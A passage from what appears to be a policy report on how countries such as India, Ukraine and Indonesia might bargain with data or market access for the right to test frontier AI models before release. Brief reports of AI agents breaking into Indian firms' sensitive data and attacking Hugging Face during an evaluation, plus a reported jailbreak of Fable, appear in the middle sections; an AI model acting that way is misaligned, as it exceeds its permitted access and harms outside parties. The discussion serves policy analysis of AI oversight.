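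Anthropic nevertheless extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had chosen organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Business Standard, citing the Financial Times, listed India among the new countries, along with Japan, South Korea and a dozen or so others. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* put the number of Indian participants in single digits. Neither Anthropic nor the participants disclosed who they were.

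It is unclear whether the Indian government itself received the model in June. Aryan's *Cert-In War Room To Work On Frontier AI Models* reported that four public bodies had access and then lost it, including CERT-In, the agency that handles computer security emergencies. But The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* describes CERT-In as only "in contention" at the time. Anthropic may have selected CERT-In but not yet connected it, since each new organisation first had to meet the company's security requirements.

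### The directive of 12 June

A place in the programme guaranteed little, as the US government showed ten days after the expansion. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive covering its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two shared the same underlying capabilities, but Fable had additional safeguards so that the public could use it. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

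The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. Governments more often apply such controls to goods like weapons and advanced chips, which they can stop at a border. The United States applied them to a service that hundreds of millions of people could already use, and it made no exception for allies. Mint's column *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* notes that the order treated a bank in Mumbai, a hospital in Nairobi and a university in Berlin alike.

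The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that Amazon said it had found a way to get Mythos-level capabilities out of Fable. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government had given it only verbal evidence. Whoever was right, an American company's report had led to the recall of a model within days of its launch, and no foreign government had comparable influence.

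American users got Mythos 5 back first. According to Fortune (2026), the government let Anthropic supply it to more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies in late June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the directive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable would return worldwide the next day and, in an update on 1 July, that access to both models was "restored".

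Access to Mythos 5 seems to have been restored only to those who had it before. Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* reported in July that only the original Glasswing participants could use it. The newspaper attributed this to continuing American restrictions, but Anthropic, the better source on the legal position, had announced that the controls on both models had ended. Even so, S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, was still seeking access through Washington. "We're talking with American counterparts to get access for Project Glasswing," he said in early July, according to NDTV Profit's *India Seeks Access To Anthropic's Project Glasswing To Stress-Test Critical Digital Infrastructure*. So Washington still had influence over who got the model after the formal controls ended.

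### What India offered and what it received

Krishnan had raised the matter in Washington in the last week of June, at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said, according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). He met Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, and said he had received an assurance that the United States would not cut off technology once it had provided it. He added that India would have to see how this worked in practice. According to Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access*, Helberg promised only further talks and a "gradual measured approach" to releasing the models.

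India had reason to be careful. The assurance was oral and came out of a meeting with the State Department, but the Commerce Department had issued the directive. The assurance also applied to access India already had, so it was of limited use to a government still waiting for Mythos.

On the public record, India obtained access to Mythos by asking for it and by having important systems to protect. Krishnan, Sitharaman, Helberg and Anthropic have not publicly mentioned anything that India offered in return. Anthropic's published reason for choosing its partners was the damage that an attack on their software could do. India joined Pax Silica in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it cannot have joined in exchange for the model, although membership may have helped it qualify as a "trusted partner". Indian commentators have suggested bargaining with the country's data or the size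 of its market, but there is no sign that officials made access to either depend on getting Mythos. The two governments could have discussed a trade in private, since Helberg described the talks as too sensitive to discuss publicly.

By October 2026, roughly half a year after India first asked, CERT-In had access to the model and was running small experiments on finding software flaws. Officials did not want to send large amounts of government data to a model on someone else's servers, so they kept the tests away from the most sensitive systems.

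India had therefore gained only a cautious form of use access. Krishnan often spoke of "stress-testing", by which he meant using Mythos to test Indian systems, whereas evaluation access would have let Indian officials test Mythos itself. The difference mattered that autumn, when CERT-In disclosed that AI agents had broken into sensitive data held by Indian firms. The Indian Express reported that the agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI. The government could not have learned in advance from use access to Mythos how an unreleased model might behave.

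While India waited, it reduced its need for Mythos. CERT-In set up what officials called a war room, where staff used other models to look for flaws. According to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), these models offered 60 to 70 per cent of the capabilities of Mythos. The figure is hard to interpret, because NDTV Profit reports that Krishnan used the same percentages for the share of the testing work that India could finish without Mythos, which is a different claim. Neither report explains who measured it. Still, substitutes of any quality reduce what India should be willing to give in return for use access. They reduce it much less for evaluation access, because testing a Chinese open-weight model does not reveal what an unreleased American one can do.

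The Indian government also sought longer-term independence. Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that, after the June directive, the government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in its AI strategy. India kept cooperating and accepted what it could get, whereas Supari had responded to a similar dependence by withholding viruses.

### The problem of two gatekeepers

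A state that wants evaluation access needs the consent of both the developer and the developer's home government. In June Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers and publicly disagreed with the directive, but it obeyed. Even if the US government allowed Anthropic to give Indian testers a model, Anthropic could still decline because it was short of computing power or doubted the testers' security.

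The home government does not always need a formal order to restrict access. Gold also reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". In September, a White House request was also enough to hold up testing by the British government's AISI.

The need for two consents weakens a threat to withhold something. In the model introduced with the Indonesian case, withholding is credible if p × G > w, where p is the state's chance of success, G its gain and w its own loss. Let a be the chance that the developer agrees, and b the chance that the home government then allows the agreement. Both must happen, so

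p = a × b

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state values evaluation access at 40 and loses 10 by withholding. If the developer decided alone and had a 60 per cent chance of agreeing, the state could expect to gain 0.6 × 40 = 24, and its threat would be credible. If the home government also had to allow the agreement, and had only a 20 per cent chance of doing so, p would fall to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The expected gain would then be 4.8, which is less than the loss of 10, so the state would do better not to withhold.

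The calculation also assumes that a state keeps what it wins, but a home government can end the arrangement later, as happened to users of Fable. If the gain of 40 came from four years of testing and Washington stopped the testing after one, the state would have received about 10, only enough to offset the loss from withholding.

The loss may also fall on the wrong gatekeeper. A state that stops buying from an American developer hurts the developer first. The US government suffers only indirectly, through lost tax or an unhappy industry, and may care more about keeping the model from foreign agencies. The developer can lobby on the state's behalf, which would raise b. Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department for two weeks in June, but it was trying to rescue its own product.

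Indonesia was in a better position than states excluded from AI testing, although it too needed the consent of companies and of governments that could stop exports. Those governments sat with it in the World Health Assembly, where they could hold out for four years but could not adopt rules without Indonesia and its allies. An excluded state has no vote at Anthropic, at OpenAI or in Washington. India belongs to Pax Silica and can speak at the United Nations, but neither can require a developer to give Indian testers access to a model.

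The US government's case against wider evaluation access would probably rest on security. Testers often work with a model whose safeguards the developer has removed, and a government that watches such a model break into a simulated network can learn to attack a real one. This fear is reasonable, since governments want these models for attack. The Indian Express cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos in offensive operations. The best reply is that a developer can control testing much more tightly than ordinary use. It keeps the weights on its own computers and can record every query, limit the number of runs and disconnect a tester who misbehaves. A few more government institutes working under those conditions would add little to the risk from a model that Anthropic was willing to let about 200 organisations use. Testers could still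 remember any attack methods they saw, but governments that Washington trusts less could be limited to the version with its safeguards on. They would learn less about the model's underlying abilities, but could still find out whether its safeguards held in their own languages.

### Staff and secure facilities

Evaluation access is worth little to a government that has nobody to do the testing. In AISI's Zero Energy exercise, for example, a hundred runs of GPT-6 Astra would cost about $43,000 at the median cost per run. The larger expense was the five months that AISI's staff spent building the simulated network.

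A government would need to have its tests ready before a model arrived, and people to keep changing them as models improved. President Trump's executive order asked developers to give US agencies 30 days with a model before release, and a foreign tester is unlikely to get longer. An Indian institute might want a copy of a payment network like the ones Indian banks use, and test questions in Hindi and Tamil. These local needs would be good reasons for India to test models itself instead of reading British results.

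The staff would need to include engineers to build the environment and connect the model to it, and security specialists to judge whether a successful attack came from real ability or from a mistake in the set-up, such as the faulty router setting in Zero Energy. Someone must also know the systems under threat well enough to say whether a result matters to a bank or a power company.

Secure facilities keep a test from harming outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A government with less experience than OpenAI would need a network that the model could not leave and staff who could monitor the run and stop it. It would also need to store the results securely, because a list of unrepaired flaws in common software is useful to any criminal or foreign agency that steals it, and one leak could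 make the developer unwilling to cooperate.

India did not yet have an institute to do this. The government announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025 and advertised for a director in May 2026. That autumn, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* complained that the institute was still not running and that no other Indian body existed solely to test models before they reached Indian users. India has capable people in CERT-In and its universities, and officials listed 13 projects on safe AI. But if Anthropic had offered evaluation access in October 2026, the government would have had to assemble a team before it could accept. In the model, G would have been small, so threatening to withhold anything to obtain it would have made little sense.

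A government also needs to be able to act on what it learns. AISI can pass a warning to the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British companies. Testers in a country without such an agency could discover that a model can breach the software used in local hospitals, but have nobody to tell who could fix the software before the model is released.

### Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI

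AI benefit-sharing means that the countries and companies that build advanced AI share some of its gains with others, for example by letting them use it or by giving them computing power or money. The term resembles the biodiversity convention's "access and benefit-sharing", under which a country receives a share because it supplied the resource. Under AI benefit-sharing, a country might instead receive benefits because it is poor, is an ally or hosts a data centre.

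The June directive prompted several Indian proposals, most of them about access. Pant and Rahul, two academics writing in The Indian Express, want India to demand guaranteed computing capacity from the foreign companies whose data centres it subsidises. That could help Indian firms build and run models, but it would not let the government examine an American model before release.

Others want clearer rules on who qualifies. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Financial Express that India "should not settle for discretionary access" and should ask for the treatment allies get, or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners. Jaspreet Bindra, who co-founded the company AI&Beyond, warned in the same article that case-by-case approval could turn access into a bargaining tool. Their reasoning is close to Supari's when she rejected an offer of vaccine for Indonesia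 alone. Published criteria would make it harder to withdraw a country's access to use the models. Governments could add access to evaluate the models to those criteria, but neither Narendran nor Bindra asked for evaluation access.

Calls for oversight came separately. On 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, objected to the United States and China settling safety rules between themselves. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that he wanted India and other countries to take part in the consultations. This comes closer to a say over release than anything India requested for Mythos, but consultation on general rules would not let India block a particular model's release. The Hindustan Times article called for India to have its own testing institute to check models and the standards others write for them.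 Neither proposal explains why a developer or Washington would agree.

Anthropic intends to give priority to "safety testers", among others, when it expands Project Glasswing again. These outside testers could examine a powerful model that the public cannot use. But Anthropic would choose them, and its other partners would already be using the model.

Pant and Rahul compare frontier AI to nuclear technology, where a treaty links access to oversight. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept international inspections to check that they are not building any, and are promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty does not impose these inspections on the recognised nuclear powers. A similar AI agreement would give excluded states more access to use frontier AI and subject them to more monitoring, but would not let them test it.

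Use access already involves some monitoring of this kind. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and CERT-In limited its work with Mythos because it did not want to expose government systems to an outside company. A government that uses a foreign model may reveal much about its own weaknesses to the developer, but it would need evaluation access to learn about the weaknesses of the developer's next model.

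## Whether data could be traded for a place in AI testing

When India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, experimented with Mythos, officials kept sensitive government data away from it. AI developers need many kinds of data to train their models, so an excluded state might try to bargain with data for evaluation access, as Indonesia bargained with viruses, though its chances would depend on the data it offered.

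### Four kinds of data

A state might try to withhold four kinds of data:

- Public text, such as web pages, books and newspapers, most of which developers have already copied.
- Users' conversations with AI products.
- Specialised records that the state holds, such as hospital files, crop surveys and military footage.
- Paid labelling work, in which people mark what an image shows or judge which of two answers is better.

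The table tests each kind against the five conditions for leverage.

| Condition | Public text | Conversations | State records | Labelling work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers need it | Yes, but they have most of it | Yes, especially in local languages | Some kinds | Yes |
| The state controls it | No | Only by regulating companies | Yes | Only by regulating companies |
| It is hard to replace | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
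| Withholding costs the state little | Mostly | No, residents get worse products | Usually | No, workers lose wages |
| The user of the data can grant evaluation access | With its home government's consent | With its home government's consent | Often not | With its home government's consent |

Public text gives a government almost no leverage. Developers trained large language models mostly on the open internet, as Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) note in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, so they probably already have the archives of Indonesian newspapers. The Indonesian government could forbid further copying, but developers would still have the old copies. Newspapers can sell the new articles they publish every day, but those articles generally belong to the newspapers rather than the state.

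A state never holds users' conversations, because they go straight to the developer, but it could forbid companies to train on them. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Business Standard argues that this data is valuable. India has the second-largest number of users of both ChatGPT and Claude but provides only a fraction of their revenue, so the column infers that India currently matters to these companies more for training than for income. That may be right, but companies also often give a product away to win customers who will pay later.

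Most conversations are easy to replace with other people's. An Indian accountant's questions about a spreadsheet, asked in English, are much like a Nigerian accountant's. Conversations in Indian languages are scarcer, and a model trained on too few of them may misinterpret what patients or pupils say. But developers can pay people to speak and write in those languages. According to the column, Poseidon AI, a start-up with American investors, and non-profit groups supported by large technology companies are already collecting such material. If the government blocked the use of conversations for training, Indians would also suffer most from models that misinterpreted them.

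Labelling is even easier to move. If one country banned the work, companies could hire people in another, and the first country's workers would lose their income. Labelling that requires rare expertise is harder to move. Steckler and Winter-Levy point out that people with direct combat experience annotate Ukraine's drone footage, and few other countries have many people with that experience.

State records are the most promising, partly because the state's legal claim to them is strongest. The Business Standard column says the most valuable medical data is still in hospital systems that outsiders can seldom reach. But withholding data gives Indonesia little leverage if developers can get similar data elsewhere. Chest X-rays from Toronto have much of the same training value as those from Jakarta, so a developer that Indonesia turned away could approach a Canadian hospital. Records of a disease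 that occurs mainly in Indonesia would be harder to replace. Crop surveys are also local, and new ones come out each season, but the companies that want them most may sell farm software and have no frontier model to test.

Developers can also use synthetic data generated by a computer program, which works best when a program can check the result. A computer can produce a million arithmetic problems and confirm every answer, but it cannot confirm that a simulated tank crew behaves like a real one unless someone has observed real crews. Steckler and Winter-Levy think synthetic data cannot yet reliably replace combat data, though they concede it is improving rapidly.

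### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine comes closest to using data the way Indonesia used viruses. Its drones film the war constantly, and companies that build military AI want the footage. In Hunder's *Ukraine touts 'priceless' battlefield data as key to West's support*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister, described the data as one of Kyiv's "cards" in negotiations with friendly countries. He said Ukraine was "very careful" about sharing it.

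Fedorov became defence minister in January 2026, and on 12 March he announced that allied countries and Ukrainian companies could train AI models on the data. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, this would let partners train on scenes from a modern war and bring Ukraine autonomous drones and other new technology sooner. The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* reports that Ukraine also wanted, more broadly, to keep allies interested and willing to pay in the fifth year of the war.

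By August the platform, called Avengers Labs, held 5 million annotated frames showing tanks, artillery, infantry and drones, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Most come from DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to follow the battlefield. Some reports give the total as 5 million videos, but the ministry counts frames, which are single images. Ukraine has far more raw footage, which DW puts at over two million hours, with more than five terabytes arriving every day.

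Suppose a British company wants to use Ukraine's military footage to train its drone to recognise lorries at night. Once accepted, it chooses a category of footage, perhaps thousands of thermal clips of lorries in the dark. It then trains its model in an isolated online environment, where its engineers can neither watch nor download the videos. When the model is accurate enough, the company takes it away and installs it on the drone. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays a New York Times report, explains that the data is free but that companies must license any software they develop with it to the Ukrainian army.

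Steckler and Winter-Levy admire these terms because they let Ukraine keep its leverage after a single transaction. A partner can keep its trained model but not the videos, so it has to return to train another. One centre in the defence ministry manages the datasets and can change or withdraw permission. The war constantly produces new footage, so a partner that leaves also loses the material it would need to update its models.

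Ukraine's control is less complete than this suggests. Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026) reports that Avengers Labs runs on encrypted cloud servers outside the country, so Ukraine depends on a foreign host. The Ministry of Defence's second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, is built on software from the American company Palantir. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that a dataset open to NATO users gained more than 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage. A company that Ukraine refused might therefore find similar footage elsewhere, though this doesn't mean that anyone has leaked the Avengers data.

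### What Ukraine received

Germany reached an agreement in April that gives German partners access to data from DELTA and other military systems. Britain followed on 24 August and became the first foreign country with access to Avengers Labs. Fedorov was no longer defence minister by then (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*), but his policy continued, as Indonesia's had after Supari left.

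The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* says that "in return" Britain will support Ukraine with its universities, researchers and technology companies. That promise is vague, although three British start-ups had already begun pilot projects. The requirement to license software is more concrete. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in September that Britain was inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, particularly for drones that still work when the enemy jams their communications. Ukraine could soon use such drones itself.

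Britain may also have provided weapons technology in exchange. Shortly before the signing, it allowed the manufacturer MBDA to release classified information about British parts of the SCALP missile, so that Ukraine could assemble the missile itself. DroneXL (2026), a trade blog, treats this as part of the exchange. The British government's announcement mentions the missile but does not describe it that way. Britain was already one of Ukraine's closest supporters and might have allowed the release anyway.

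The United States has offered less for the data. Steckler and Winter-Levy identify continued American military support as Kyiv's immediate goal. In July the two countries signed a statement of intent that would let Ukraine send drones to America for testing and might lead to joint production, according to Raufoglu's *US, Ukraine Reach Breakthrough Agreement On Drone Cooperation*. The statement concerned Ukraine's drones, not its footage, and DroneXL found no American agreement on data by late August.

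Ukraine wanted military support and better weapons, which a country at war needs more urgently than evaluation access to frontier models. Its published terms do not include such access. It also asked its partners for things they could provide. A drone company can license its own software to the Ukrainian army, but it cannot let Ukrainian officials test an unreleased OpenAI model. The British government could not have promised that either, since a month later its own testers had to wait for Washington's consent.

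Combat data for language models comes closest to an overlap. Armed forces increasingly use these models to rank targets and support decisions, and Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that the models lack combat data because developers trained them on the internet. A frontier developer with military customers might therefore want Ukrainian data enough to offer evaluation access in return. The developer's home government would have to agree, but it might be more willing if its own armed forces would benefit.

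### The limits of Ukraine's leverage

Steckler and Winter-Levy concede that battlefield data loses value as tactics and weapons change. They add that the United States and Israel have their own combat data, that American allies are investing in drone production, and that Ukraine's partners may invest in alternatives if it restricts access too tightly.

They doubt that American and Israeli data could soon replace Ukraine's, because most of it comes from overhead surveillance and from fighting much weaker opponents. The Pentagon worries more about a conventional war full of drones, the kind Ukraine has filmed in detail. But Slovo i Dilo cites a warning from Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, that models trained on this footage may perform worse in conflicts with other weapons. A drone trained to recognise Russian tanks in snow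 might be less accurate at recognising different vehicles in a jungle.

The US armed forces also cause part of the American data shortage themselves. Steckler and Winter-Levy report that US warships produce about 150 terabytes of sensor data a day, and quote a naval official who admits that the navy captures only "minuscule percentages" of it. Better storage would give American developers more military data in general, though not footage of trench warfare.

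Ukraine also could not withhold its data as Indonesia had withheld its virus samples. Steckler and Winter-Levy judge that a country so dependent on a stronger partner cannot credibly threaten to withhold data altogether. In the earlier model, the loss from withholding, w, would include any weapons or money that an offended ally stopped sending, and that loss could easily exceed whatever Ukraine hoped to gain. So Ukraine offered access on strict terms, and its leverage came from its partners' wish to keep that access.

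Ukraine's leverage will also shrink if the war ends, because the supply of new footage will end with it. Indonesia faced a similar problem when fear of H5N1 faded.

### How the terms compare with SMTA2

SMTA2, the WHO's standard contract for companies that receive pandemic influenza viruses, also requires them to provide benefits in return for access. Ukraine keeps more control over its data than a country keeps over a virus it supplies.

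| | Avengers Labs | SMTA2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company receives | A chance to train a model on the footage | The virus itself |
| Who makes the contract | Ukraine's defence ministry | The WHO |
| What the company gives | A licence to the software it develops | Commitments it selects from a list |
| When the benefit arrives | When the software is ready | For vaccine, after a pandemic begins |
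| Who benefits | Ukraine's armed forces | Countries the WHO selects by risk and need |

According to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, the law firm Asters' guide to the March resolution, each access agreement must name the territory and period of use, describe how the ministry will monitor compliance, and set out who is liable for a breach. The permission is never exclusive, so Ukraine can offer the same footage to a British company and its German competitor. The resolution also forbids anyone to extract, copy or transfer the underlying data.

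If a company disappoints Ukraine, Ukraine can stop its training and refuse to admit it again, whereas Indonesia cannot withdraw its permission from a company that has received its virus. Ukraine would also find out fairly early whether a partner keeps its promises, since it should receive usable software within months or years. Countries that supply viruses may wait decades to learn whether companies will deliver vaccine.

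But both arrangements leave something valuable outside the supplier's control. Under the PIP Framework, a company can use a published genetic sequence without signing an agreement to receive the virus. A company that uses Avengers Labs leaves with a trained model, which retains much of what was useful in the footage. If the company then broke off relations, Ukraine could enforce the licence in court but could not remove the effect of the footage on the model. New footage matters so much to Ukraine because it is the main thing the company would still lack.

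The Ukrainian terms are also narrower in purpose, because Ukraine negotiates only for itself. They give countries that are not at war no claim to anyone's software. In that respect, Ukraine chose the kind of bargain that Supari had rejected.

### Why most data is unlike a new virus

Vaccine makers needed Indonesia's viruses because H5N1 kept changing and because so many of its human victims were in Indonesia. Most data stays useful for longer, is available elsewhere, or both. A developer that copied a million Indonesian web pages in 2023 can still use them to teach a model Indonesian grammar about as well as it could with pages from 2026.

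The earlier model can show how much this matters. Suppose a state hands over a copy of some data and later refuses to send more. Let V be the value to the developer of having fully up-to-date data, and d the share of that value that an old copy loses each year. After n years the developer's loss is

L = V × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 100 and the state has withheld new data for two years. If the data is ordinary text that loses 2 per cent of its value a year, L is about 4. If it is drone footage that loses half its value a year, L is 75. Suppose also that the developer has a 20 per cent chance of finding a substitute and would lose 20 by granting evaluation access. Its expected loss from refusing access is about 3 for the text and 60 for the footage, so only a state with the footage has leverage.

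Ukraine's ban on copying further strengthens its bargaining position. A company that has kept no copies of the footage cannot train its next model even on the old material, so it loses more than the formula suggests. Such a ban would add little bargaining power if the data were ordinary text, which anyone can collect from another website.

Few other kinds of data are both changing and local. Hospital records from the first weeks of an outbreak might qualify until the disease spread, because doctors elsewhere would not yet have seen it. Steckler and Winter-Levy suggest German and Japanese factories, whose sensors constantly produce data that could help train robots. However, private companies own most of that data, so the government would have to persuade or compel them to withhold it. A robot maker could also build its own factory to collect similar data, which it could not do for data from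 a war.

Speech in a small language is local but changes slowly. A government that recorded thousands of hours of it could probably sell the collection once for a good price, but would have much less to offer the next year. It could follow Ukraine's example and let developers train on the recordings without handing them over, but developers could instead pay speakers to make new recordings.

### Indian proposals to bargain with data

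Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, has made the most specific proposal. He chaired an expert group on data for India's AI summit, and argued there that companies should get access to Indian data only if they deposit the weights of every model "enriched by Indian data" at facilities in India. The weights would be held in escrow, so Indian companies could use them only if the developer or its government cut off normal access. In Mint, Matthan compares this with Brazil's purchases of military aircraft in the 1960s and 1970s, when the government made foreign suppliers teach manufacturing methods to engineers at Embraer, which later became a successful maker of passenger jets.

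The proposal addresses a real danger, as the American directive of June 2026 demonstrated. But developers would give up a lot by accepting it. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model without the developer's permission, and probably remove its safeguards. The American government had stopped foreigners from even using Fable remotely, so it would be unlikely to let Anthropic store the weights in India. In the bargaining model, the cost of conceding, c, is far higher for this proposal than for letting a few Indian officials query an unreleased model remotely.

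It would also be hard to decide which models count as enriched. Most frontier models were trained on some Indian text, so India could claim the weights of nearly all of them. But developers already have that text and can keep it without agreeing to anything. A narrower rule about health records would be easier to apply, but it would cover fewer models, and a developer could avoid it by leaving the records out.

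Brazil's aircraft deals are also a doubtful precedent for trading data. Brazil was buying the aircraft, so a supplier that refused its terms could lose the sale. Matthan's other examples concern technology licences and access to the Chinese market. They are better evidence that a state can bargain with purchases or market access than that it can bargain with data.

Matthan expects India's data advantage to disappear once models approach human-level performance across fields, and writes that India therefore has to act quickly. His prediction is plausible for general conversation and reasoning, but less so for facts that change. Even a very capable model would need new information to identify which crop disease had reached Punjab this month.

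The Business Standard column takes a softer line than Matthan. It opposes withholding Indian users' data, but argues that the government should demand more than "apps and marketing" for it, such as computing power for public use, advanced chips, training for researchers and perhaps a share of revenue. Developers could meet these demands more easily than Matthan's, but a government that had already ruled out withholding the data would have to rely on persuasion or its other powers.

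One of the column's proposals comes close to AI testing, as it would require foreign developers to disclose how they have evaluated their models for harms and biases in Indian settings. The government would be briefed on test results but would not get evaluation access. Matthan's escrow would not provide it either, since India would receive the weights as insurance and could use them only after a cut-off.

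Neither writer asks for evaluation access in exchange for data, and the Indian government has not publicly made its data conditional even on access to Mythos. A government that wanted such an exchange might do better to offer test data than training data. Indian officials could, for example, write several thousand questions in Hindi and Tamil to test whether a model would help someone attack an Indian payment system. If they gave the questions to the developer, it could train the model to refuse those particular requests, and the test would no longer show how the model handled new ones. The officials would therefore have good reason to keep the questions secret and run the test themselves, and they could write new questions for each model. India could not force the developer to grant access, because the developer could hire Hindi and Tamil speaker to write its own test. But the Indian test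 would be useful to the developer only if Indian officials took part in the testing.

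## Whether market access and infrastructure could be traded

A secret Indian test might make a developer want to cooperate, but the developer could still decline. A government has more power over what companies sell to its residents. It could bar a developer from offering a model in the country until the government's own institute, or a foreign one it trusted, had tested the model. Some governments also have land, electricity or minerals that AI companies need.

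### How a market condition would work

Suppose Indonesia passed such a law, and an American developer planned to launch a model in March. In January the developer would notify an Indonesian institute and give its staff remote access to the model. The institute would have 30 days to test it. If the institute approved the model, sales could begin. If it rejected the model, or the developer refused the test, the government would order internet providers to block the service and would forbid Indonesian companies to pay for it.

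The law would control only the Indonesian launch. The developer could ignore the January deadline, release the model elsewhere in March and delay the Indonesian launch. Indonesian officials would then be testing a model that criminals abroad could already use against Indonesian hospitals. To see models before they are released anywhere, Indonesia would have to make early testing worthwhile for developers, perhaps by letting any developer that submitted its model in time launch in Indonesia on the same day as in the United States.

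Relying on tests by a foreign institute, such as Britain's AISI, would be less work for Indonesia, and the developer would not have to support another team of testers. But Indonesian officials would receive only a briefing and could not choose what AISI tested. Indonesia would also have had to wait when the White House held models back from AISI in September 2026.

### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

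In January 2026 two excluded states showed that they were willing to block a foreign model. People were using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexual images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, the first countries to do so (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*).

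Before blocking Grok, Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices on 3 and 8 January to xAI and to X Corp, which runs the social network X, demanding effective technical and moderation safeguards. The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026) quotes the regulator's complaint that X Corp's replies relied mainly on users to report abuse and ignored risks in the tool's design. Indonesia demanded an explanation of the harm Grok was doing, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok Over AI-Generated Deepfake Concerns* (2026). It acted under a 2020 ministerial regulation on private electronic services (VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*).

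Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after 12 days. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that officials had met X representatives two days earlier, and that the regulator said X had since confirmed that the required measures were in place. Indonesia held out for a written commitment. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reports that X Corp promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal enforcement and procedures for handling incidents. On 1 February, 22 days after the block began, the communications ministry announced that it had started restoring access. The ministry promised to check that X Corp kept its word and threatened to block Grok again if the company did not.

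Both governments therefore obtained commitments from a company that had answered the Associated Press with an automated message reading "Legacy Media Lies". It is harder to judge how much the blocks contributed, because X would probably have had to improve Grok's safeguards anyway. Grok had already restricted image generation to paying users. Britain's media regulator was investigating X and could fine it up to 10 per cent of its global revenue, and the European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

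The two governments also asked for better safeguards, which were much easier to grant than evaluation access. xAI could improve them without Washington's permission, and the US government had no obvious reason to object. Neither Indonesia nor Malaysia asked to test the next version of Grok before release. Their officials could find the fault in the current version by using it, as anyone could, but they could not learn what an unreleased model could do that way. The blocks are fairly good evidence that a medium-sized market can help to win safeguards in a public product, but much weaker evidence that it could win a place in testing.

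### The European Union's right to evaluate

The European Union has a far larger market and has written its demands into law, but in May 2026 it still depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

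On 2 August the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand technical documents, evaluate models and order changes (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

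Before testing a model, the AI Office would normally use its power under Article 91 of the Act to require documents and other information from the developer. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Stan describes this as a power to evaluate models before release, but the procedure does not require every new model to be tested first.

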